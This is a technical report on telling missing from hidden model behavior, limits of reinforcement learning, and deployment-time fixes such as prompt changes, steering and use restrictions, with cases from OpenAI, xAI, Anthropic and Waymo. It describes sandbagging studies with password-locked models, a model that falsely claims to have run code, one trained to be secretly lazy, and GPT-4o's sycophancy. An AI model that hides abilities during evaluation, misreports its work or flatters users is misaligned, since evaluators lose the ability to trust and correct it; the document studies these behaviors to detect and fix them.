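### Telling missing behavior from hidden behavior

When no sample passes, the model may lack the behavior or may have it without showing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, they would let the prompt ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not let it include a French–English dictionary.

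An operator can look for hidden behavior by using progressively deeper access to the model:

| Access | If the behavior appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Selection can work with a large enough batch | β is probably below 3/n for this prompt |
| Other prompts | The model has the behavior, unless the prompt supplied it | Another prompt might still work |
| Activation changes | The weights probably hold the behavior | The change may have used the wrong layer, direction or size |
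| Brief fine-tuning | The behavior was hidden, or is easy to learn | The behavior is more likely to be missing |

To find out how reliable these tests are, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password sees only the weak performance.

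Prompting is not a reliable way to find such abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that other prompts did not consistently restore the performance of models locked in this way. ("Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during an evaluation.)

Changing activations can work much better, depending on how it is done. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations when it performed well and when it performed badly. They then set the activations' position along the direction between the two states to its value in the good state, rather than adding a steering vector. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models, while random directions recovered almost none.

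One of their models shows why weaker changes fail. Its position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy hardly improved until the position had moved about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. An operator who tried only that could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

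The method also failed completely on models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal computation as well as the answers. These models still had the ability, so even a strong activation method can miss it.

Le and colleagues also needed a few examples of the model performing well, which they got for the locked models by using the password. An evaluator who has the password doesn't need a test for hidden abilities, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out. That paper instead gets its examples by writing the beginning of the model's response, which partly restores the ability.

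Fine-tuning is the most powerful of these tests. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues also restored full performance with one correct demonstration.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to imitate one that was very bad at math, it rarely produced a correct solution that they could reward, so training recovered little of its math ability, even though that ability was still in the weights. A failure of this kind of training therefore suggests a small β rather than a missing ability.

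Success with fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because training can teach a new behavior as well as reveal an existing one. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, models with no hidden ability sometimes improved too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly distinguish the two cases.

How easily a model learns a behavior can help to distinguish behaviors it already has, but that are hard to find, from those it lacks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that trains only a small random share of the available parameters and compares the result with training all of them. The test was applied to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. Training 5% of the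 parameters on examples of this behavior produced 64% of the effect of full training. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search had not found in the model. With too many parameters, the model learned all three behaviors, and with too few it learned none, so the test needs comparisons with other behaviors or models.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) similarly reports that models learned facts faster if they had already partly encoded them. But slow learning doesn't prove that a behavior is missing. Kane and colleagues trained one model to be secretly lazy and leave tasks unfinished, and at 5% of parameters it struggled to learn laziness just as the other models did. Because they studied tendencies that models were capable of showing, it is less clear how well the test would identify a missing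 skill.

All of this evidence may understate the difficulty of natural cases. Researchers deliberately trained both the hidden ability and the lock into these models, and Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

### A driving model that could brake but often didn't

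*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar diagnosis of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then plans a trajectory. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's sampled trajectories hit the obstacle.

There were three possible explanations: the model's image processing missed the obstacle, the planner was unable to produce a safe stop, or the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

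To test the first, Cercola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier identified almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, so the representation contained that information. They then removed one input at a time, and removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning mattered even less. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters.

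One experiment used gradient guidance to test whether the planner could stop safely. At each step of generating a trajectory, the guidance pushed the trajectory toward stopping short of the obstacle, whose exact position was supplied. The weights and all other inputs stayed the same. The share of trajectories that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All of the remaining cases were at a distance of 8 meters, where a car or truck left no room to stop.

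In other tests, the model kept replanning as the car approached a stopped vehicle. Without guidance, the car hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24 cases that required braking. With guidance, it hit the vehicle in none of them.

Most of the unguided trajectories from 8 meters also braked almost to a stop, but too late. The model could therefore already brake, and the problem was that the obstacle had too little effect on when it did. The guided stops alone would not have shown that the model could brake, because guidance pushes on the trajectory directly, and a strong enough push might create a stop that the model could never have produced alone.

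Selecting among samples might not have been enough, since Cercola and colleagues report that all six sampled trajectories hit the obstacle in 21.5% of real scenes. However, the paper also reports that only 2.5% of samples hit the obstacle in logged scenes. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the true share of scenes where all six samples fail is uncertain.

The dangerous scenes had to be constructed because driving logs contain so few. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of logs, only a handful of frames show a car driving at speed toward a stationary obstacle, because human drivers normally avoid this. A model could fail in nearly all such situations and still have a good average score.

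### Warning signs while the system runs

No test covers every situation, so operators also need warnings during deployment. The most obvious warning is an empty batch, but a single one can easily be bad luck. With β = 0.3 and eight samples per decision, 5.8% of batches are empty. Raising an alarm at every empty batch would cause a false alarm in about 95% of episodes with 50 decisions. Waiting for two in a row reduces this to about 14%, and waiting for three to about 1%, assuming that decisions are independent. The fallback still has to take over at every empty batch, even without an alarm.

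A falling feasible fraction can give an earlier warning. If six of eight samples pass at one decision, then three, then one, the robot may be heading for a dead end. But the fraction may stay high until the robot has committed to a blocked route, so Moroncelli and Roveda's learned estimate of viability is useful. If a chatbot refuses when no response passes, its operator can track refusals by topic.

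These signals are only as reliable as the safety check. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies robots that use a learned model to predict whether an action is safe. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing method trains several predictors and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but here the predictors agreed on a wrong prediction, and the car crashed. In a more complex task with a robot arm, the same warning went off so often that the robot frequently stalled.

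Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot's sensors show a moment later. Their method keeps a margin for error, widens it when errors exceed it too often and narrows it otherwise. The safety filter assumes the worst outcome within that margin. In the simulation, the margin grew as soon as the car entered the slippery area, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

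The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the robot arm, there is a 95% probability that errors exceed the margin in at most 30% of steps plus 17 more, which is 47 steps in an episode of 100. The guarantee also assumes that the new run is statistically similar to the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene.

Other monitors detect failure directly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One measures how abruptly the policy's planned actions change over time, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel detects failures only as they happen, which may be too late to prevent a collision. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) covers monitors that forecast violations,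 but notes that runtime monitoring in general gives weaker guarantees than full verification.

Combining detectors catches more failures but can also raise more false alarms. Cercola and colleagues tested automatic triggers for their guidance. An image-based detector caught 71% of hazards and called for a stop in 11% of ordinary scenes. Adding the model's written reasoning as a second trigger raised these figures to 87% and 18%. If one scene in 100 contained a hazard, fewer than one in 20 of the combined system's stops would be for a real hazard. Unnecessary stops on a busy road are also dangerous.

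## Whether further training adds the missing behavior

Further training can fail to add a required behavior that a frozen model lacks. It can fail for the same reason as selection, because a common way of training language models also starts from the model's own samples.

### Learning from successes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers each training problem several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. An update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The table shows what 10,000 attempts would produce for three values of β, here the probability that one attempt shows the required behavior. The last column assumes a check that wrongly accepts 1% of failures.

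| β | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Failures accepted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | almost 100% | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

At β = 0.0001, training would reinforce about one real success and 100 mistakes. An imperfect check can do more lasting damage in training than in selection, because training builds the check's errors into the weights.

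But β can change during training. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 40% of the time. It completes the task in only 0.01% of attempts but similar three-step tasks in 6.4%, which is enough to learn from. If practice on the short tasks raises the success rate per step to 90%, β for the ten-step task rises to 35%. Training on gradually harder problems relies on this effect, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes it for problems that the model never solves at first.

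### The dispute over base-model limits

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a language model can do or only makes its existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem, this is the availability 1 − (1 − β)^k.

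The trained models did better than the base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 samples per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved with 256 samples fell.

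Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

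They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Falling averages can't establish that, since losses on some problems can hide new abilities on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found both gains and losses. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes may be luck, because a problem with a 1/256 chance of success per sample has a 37% chance of producing no success in 256 samples.

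Their second experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1, so training could change the model even when all eight attempts failed, presumably by making its usual mistakes less likely.

Another reply is that most training runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation. They find that training changes a model's internal representations very little at first, so it mostly improves what the model already does well. They argue that longer training can get past this stage in domains where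 the base model does badly.

Stronger evidence comes from tasks where researchers control all of the training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce long strings to a single target symbol, rewarding only a correctly formatted answer that ended in that symbol. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

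The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning on easier problems only, it reliably solved problems this hard within 16 samples. It had learned to merge rules into shortcuts. For example, ae → c and bc → a combine into bae → a. Training strengthened the single steps first, and merged steps became common only after thousands of iterations.

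The token limit exaggerates the gap, because the base model might have solved many of these problems step by step with a higher limit. But its original training data contained no merged steps, so the shortcuts were new. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify Boolean circuits.

Other results suggest limits to this kind of novelty. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that skills learned on programming problems carried over to variants and combinations, but success stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training improved arithmetic without changing how models internally represent reasoning errors. This fits the skeptical view, though a model could gain abilities without changing that representation. Much of the evidence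 on both sides comes from small models, so we can't infer much about the limits of the largest ones.

### Combining skills

A new safety rule may require a model to combine skills it has learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that transform strings. After a model had learned the single functions, reinforcement learning on simple combinations taught it to handle new combinations, including longer ones, but next-token training on the same data did not. In a separate post, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach combination either. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that models that had mastered two math skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training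 on combined tasks, which also improves the single skills.

But training on combinations doesn't always work. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. Although the model could already solve the individual parts, it improved only if its earlier worked examples had included problems with two linked parts.

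*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests why the results differ. In its experiments, models that reliably performed every component could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, the models could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. An operator should therefore measure β for the whole behavior, since a model that is competent at the parts may still produce no successes for training to reinforce.

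### How much a model must already have learned

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much early exposure a model needs for later training to work. They pretrained small models on ten billion tokens of synthetic math word problems. Problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, took 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. Problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school, took only two operations, and the researchers varied how many of these problems the data contained. All models then received the same reinforcement learning on problems from both settings with up to 20 operations.

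Reinforcement learning failed to transfer to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, transfer worked even for problems with 20 operations, and the gains in pass@128 reached 60 percentage points.

One percent of ten billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, a large number of simple word problems. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The distinction is important for a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, where one percent would be tens of billions of tokens or more.

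In another experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on those, whatever problems it used. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this explains the dispute, because the benchmarks that show no gain are testing skills that pretraining already covers well.

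The kind of exposure also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B worked examples whose steps ran forward from the start of a problem, backward from its result, or in a mixture of both. Forward reasoning suits evaluating an expression, and backward reasoning suits solving for an unknown. The table shows accuracy on longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples | Evaluating, before → after | Solving for an unknown, before → after |
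|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved the methods the model had learned from the examples and, where there were two, taught it when to use each, but it never produced the missing method.

### Behavior from outside the model

Demonstrations avoid the shortage of successes because somebody else supplies them. The difference is easy to calculate for a model that chooses among responses by giving each one a score and converting the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax formula. Suppose only response y earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The average update in reinforcement learning raises the score of y in proportion to

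π(y) · (1 − π(y))

Supervised training on a demonstration of y raises it in proportion to

1 − π(y)

The second update is 1/π(y) times as large as the first, so if π(y) = 0.0001, it is 10,000 times as large. This ratio equals the coverage coefficient when y is the only feasible response.

In distillation, a stronger model provides the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, the distilled one had clearly higher pass@k throughout the range they tested. The random detours that O'Mahoney and colleagues added to robot demonstrations likewise supplied movements that the original demonstrations lacked. (SaFormer's added runs are an intermediate case, because the model generated them itself under stricter targets.)

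Demonstrations and reinforcement learning can also complement each other. With the same total computation, Zhang, Neubig and Yue got 10.8% better results on their hardest problems by training on solved examples before reinforcement learning than by using reinforcement learning alone. But producing such examples requires a person or model that can already do the task under the new constraint.

### Pretraining robots for later adjustment

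Developers can also prepare a policy for changes that they can't yet specify. Wagenmaker and colleagues, whose method adds variety where demonstrations leave doubt, measure what a policy retains by the largest γ for which

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_demo(a | s)

for every state s and action a, where π_demo is the demonstrator's policy. At γ = 0.1, the robot needs at most about ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce any action the demonstrator takes. With A possible actions and H steps, their method achieves a γ of roughly 1/(A + H) for the demonstrator's rarer actions. They prove that no method with an equally good performance guarantee can do much better than 1/A in general.

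For real robots, the method trains many predictors on resampled copies of the demonstrations and adds more noise to the actions the policy learns to imitate where the predictors disagree. The test used a robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice runs to train a scoring function, best-of-N succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 for an ordinary clone. For picking up a banana, which the demonstrations had not shown, best-of-N succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and the clone in 10 of 20.

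The variety also helped when reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights. On the simulated nut-fitting task, the policy needed about half as many samples as the cloned policy to reach 75% success.

Best-of-N benefited mostly from having more actions to choose from. On a simulated lifting task, success was 82.7% when the clone did the practice runs and the more varied policy supplied the candidates, and 29.4% when the roles were reversed. The guarantee covers only what the demonstrator might do, so it does not extend to a detour that no demonstrator would take.

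### Side effects and new tests

Further training can damage abilities that it doesn't target. In an image-classification experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on rare classes first improved pass@k and then reduced it, because the model forgot the common ones. They report similar forgetting in language models after prolonged training on hard problems. Supervised training may cause more forgetting. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on math preserved other abilities more reliably than supervised training did.

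Loss of variety matters especially to operators who expect more constraints later. In a run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, continuing training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. An operator who trains a model this way to meet one new rule may find the model harder to steer toward the next.

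Retraining also makes old test results less useful. Some of that evidence still applies with best-of-N, because selecting from N samples can make a response at most N times as likely. Retraining has no such limit, so training a robot to avoid a new keep-out area could change how it grips a cup. The operator therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as test the new rule. Changes to prompts or activations and edits by safety filters also lack this limit, so they require new tests even though the weights stay the same.

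## Deployment-time fixes in practice and when to rely on them

Retraining takes time and requires repeating old tests, so a company whose system misbehaves in public often changes something around the model first. Most accounts of these fixes come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to describe them favorably. The accounts include dates and causes, but rarely measurements of how often the model could already do what the company wanted.

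### Prompt changes at OpenAI and xAI

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but no test in the release process measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

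OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote that the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no rates of sycophancy before and after the change. The original system prompt may have been part of the fault. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said it had unintended effects. It told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, so the fix may have worked partly by removing a bad instruction. The rollback replaced the weights, so it wasn't steering. It worked because OpenAI still had a version without the fault, but a company facing a new constraint may have no earlier version that meets it.

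xAI's chatbot Grok had a fault that came more clearly from its prompt. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code change the night before had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI then removed the old code.

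On July 12, Elon Musk gave a different explanation for the trouble with Grok's political answers. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success, and he blamed "garbage" in the foundation model. He may be right, but several hours is a short time to search for a prompt that works.

The newly released Grok 4 then began searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder, its prompt did not instruct it to do this, so here xAI had to steer the model away from something it did on its own. On July 15, xAI announced prompt changes, including a new line instructing Grok to base its answers on independent analysis (Willison, 2025). xAI said that the searches stopped.

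### Prompt fixes in 2026

Sometimes a company finds the cause of a fault too late to train it out of the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and the company traced this to a reward it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

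OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even without that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool. The company hasn't reported how well the instruction worked.

Anthropic measured a side effect of a prompt change in Claude Code, its programming tool. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so on April 16, 2026 the company added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.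 One showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In the United States, robotaxi companies have to report safety defects to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, so their fixes are better documented. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. An update had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, causing some to move out of the way as if they were blocking the bus.

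The first known case was on September 22, 2025. Waymo decided on a fix on October 30 and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, eight weeks after that first case. The cars could already stop and wait, so the fix only had to change which consideration took priority. (The filing calls it a software update and doesn't specify whether any trained weights changed.)

It is unclear whether the fix worked. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained in a letter that five violations had happened after Waymo's November 5 assurance that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus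 Safety Violations* (2026).

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix. We can't tell from the count whether the rate of violations fell, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterward was up to a year. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

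### Keeping cars away from floods

When a system can't handle a situation, its operator can try to keep it out of that situation. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather information and changes to their maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these restrictions as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

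A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, that the flooding had started before the official flash flood advisory. Waymo also used inputs other than advisories, but evidently those didn't keep the car away either. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio.

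Waymo took the same approach to closed construction zones on freeways. An NHTSA recall notice describes limits on freeway driving while Waymo develops software to detect and avoid the zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars at the end of November 2026, after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

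An operator can restrict a policy's use without needing new behavior from it, but must recognize the dangerous situation in advance. The Atlanta car failed because the operator recognized the danger too late.

### Why a failed fix reveals little about coverage

None of these accounts reports the feasible fraction β, which makes it hard to tell why a fix failed. The instruction may have been badly worded, the trigger may have come too late, or the fix may have covered only one of several ways to reach the model.

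In January 2026, for example, after a public outcry over sexualized images of women and children, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as DW reports. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the separate Grok chatbot with photos of themselves and each other. It produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The public account had largely stopped producing them.

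Of these cases, this one comes closest to measuring coverage. The chatbot produced no such image in 18% of the first attempts and 33% of the later ones, although the difference could be chance. In seven cases it explained that the request was inappropriate, so it could clearly refuse. But the reporters used many different prompts, and we can't tell whether it refused each of them some of the time or a few of them every time. Selecting among samples could help a lot if it sometimes refused every prompt, but very little if it only ever refused a few.

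At little expense, a company could sample each of 100 difficult prompts 50 times before and after a change, then publish the pass rate for every prompt.

### The case for fixing systems after deployment

Supporters of deployment-time fixes mainly point to speed. Suppose a fault causes 100 incidents a day and retraining takes 90 days. A fix that immediately stops 90% of incidents will prevent 8,100 of them before the retrained model is ready. For GPT-5.5, training was already under way, so a prompt was the quickest fix.

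Developers also value being able to undo a change. Anthropic could delete its instruction about length, but to undo retraining, a company has to keep the old weights and switch every user back to them.

Another argument for deployment-time fixes is that unchanged weights don't need to be validated again, though the system around them does. Anthropic's experience suggests that even one added line needs broad testing.

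Retraining isn't a safe default either. GPT-4o became sycophantic because of a training update that had passed OpenAI's tests.

### The case against making them the main safeguard

The main objection to selection and reweighting is that they can't produce behavior the model almost never shows, and the model may fail in exactly the situations the new rule covers.

Steering is also easier to remove than training. For example, OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction about goblins. This is acceptable for an instruction about goblins, but a safety rule can't protect people from users who can delete it. A fix may also apply to only one product, as X's restrictions on the Grok account did.

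Fixes can also interfere with each other. Anthropic found that its length limit hurt quality when combined with other prompt changes. A prompt with 20 instructions has 190 pairs that might conflict, and few companies will test them all.

A temporary fix that seems to work makes retraining less urgent. Operators can guard against this by setting a date on which the fix expires unless new tests support keeping it.

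These objections don't outweigh the value of a quick response, but they suggest that an operator should rely on steering as the main safeguard only after measurements show that the model produces the required behavior often enough and that its behavior is safe the rest of the time.

### A decision procedure

An operator with a frozen model and a new constraint can proceed as follows:

1. State the constraint precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an output passes. Specify whether it applies to single actions or to a whole course of behavior.
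2. Decide whether inaction satisfies it. If it does, measure separately how often the system obeys the rule and how often it also completes the task. If it doesn't, count only samples that do both.
3. Measure β in the hardest situations, with many samples in each. If none of n samples passes, β could still be as high as about 3/n. Try other prompts before concluding that the behavior is missing.
4. Set the sampling budget N from the time and money available, and calculate how often a batch will be empty, which is (1 − β)^N.
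5. Check the safety proxy on the model's own outputs, especially how often it accepts unsafe ones. Test the full pipeline at the planned N, because safety hacking can get worse as N grows.
6. Test the fallback, including at the busiest times.
7. Choose what to do, using the table below.

| What the tests show | Choice |
|---|---|
| β is high enough for the budget, the check is accurate and the fallback is safe | Steer |
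| β is too low, but a filter, planner or person can supply the right action | Override from outside |
| β is too low only in situations that the operator can reliably recognize and avoid | Restrict use |
| β is too low in common situations, and the operator can get examples of the behavior or successes to reward | Retrain, and restrict or pause the system until then |
| None of these makes the system safe enough | Withdraw |

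The choices can be combined. Waymo, for example, restricted its cars while developing a permanent remedy for floods.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day about medicines, and a new rule requires every answer to include the correct warnings for the other drugs the patient takes. A refusal would obey the rule but not help the patient, so we count only correct answers with the right warnings toward β. Testing shows that β is 0.02 for every question, and the operator can generate at most 50 samples per question.

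The probability that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.364. Availability is therefore about 64%, and roughly 3,600 questions a day go to the fallback. If pharmacists answer these at five minutes each, they will spend about 300 hours a day on them, or about 38 eight-hour shifts.

The next table shows what more samples or a better prompt would achieve.

| β | N | Availability | Questions left to the fallback each day |
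|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 63.6% | 3,642 |
| 0.02 | 228 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 92.3% | 769 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 99.5% | 52 |

If the system draws up to 228 samples one at a time and stops at the first that passes, it needs 49.5 on average, slightly fewer than a fixed batch of 50. However, some patients will wait much longer for an answer.

All of this assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the bad ones, and the system draws 50 samples and picks at random among those that pass. The number of questions reaching the fallback then falls to about 2,200 a day, but about 2,600 patients a day get an answer with wrong or missing warnings. Reducing that to ten a day would require a check that accepts only about one in 31,000 bad answers.

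The result also depends on β being the same for every question. If β were 0.2 for a tenth of the questions and zero for the rest, at least 9,000 questions a day would go to the fallback.

With these numbers, the operator shouldn't rely on selection alone. A better first step would be to look up the patient's drugs in a reliable database and put the relevant warnings in the prompt, then measure β again. If β stays low, the operator could limit the chatbot to questions about a single medicine while retraining it.

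### When refusing or stopping is unsafe

In this example the fallback handles more than a third of all questions, so it needs to be tested as thoroughly as the model. By the 3/n rule, even if it answered 300 test questions without a failure, it could still fail about 36 times a day.

A refusal may be one of those failures. Someone who asks about two drugs after taking both may need urgent help, and a bare refusal could delay it. A safer fallback would tell the person how to reach emergency services or a poison center.

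Robotaxis can cause harm in a similar way by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion.

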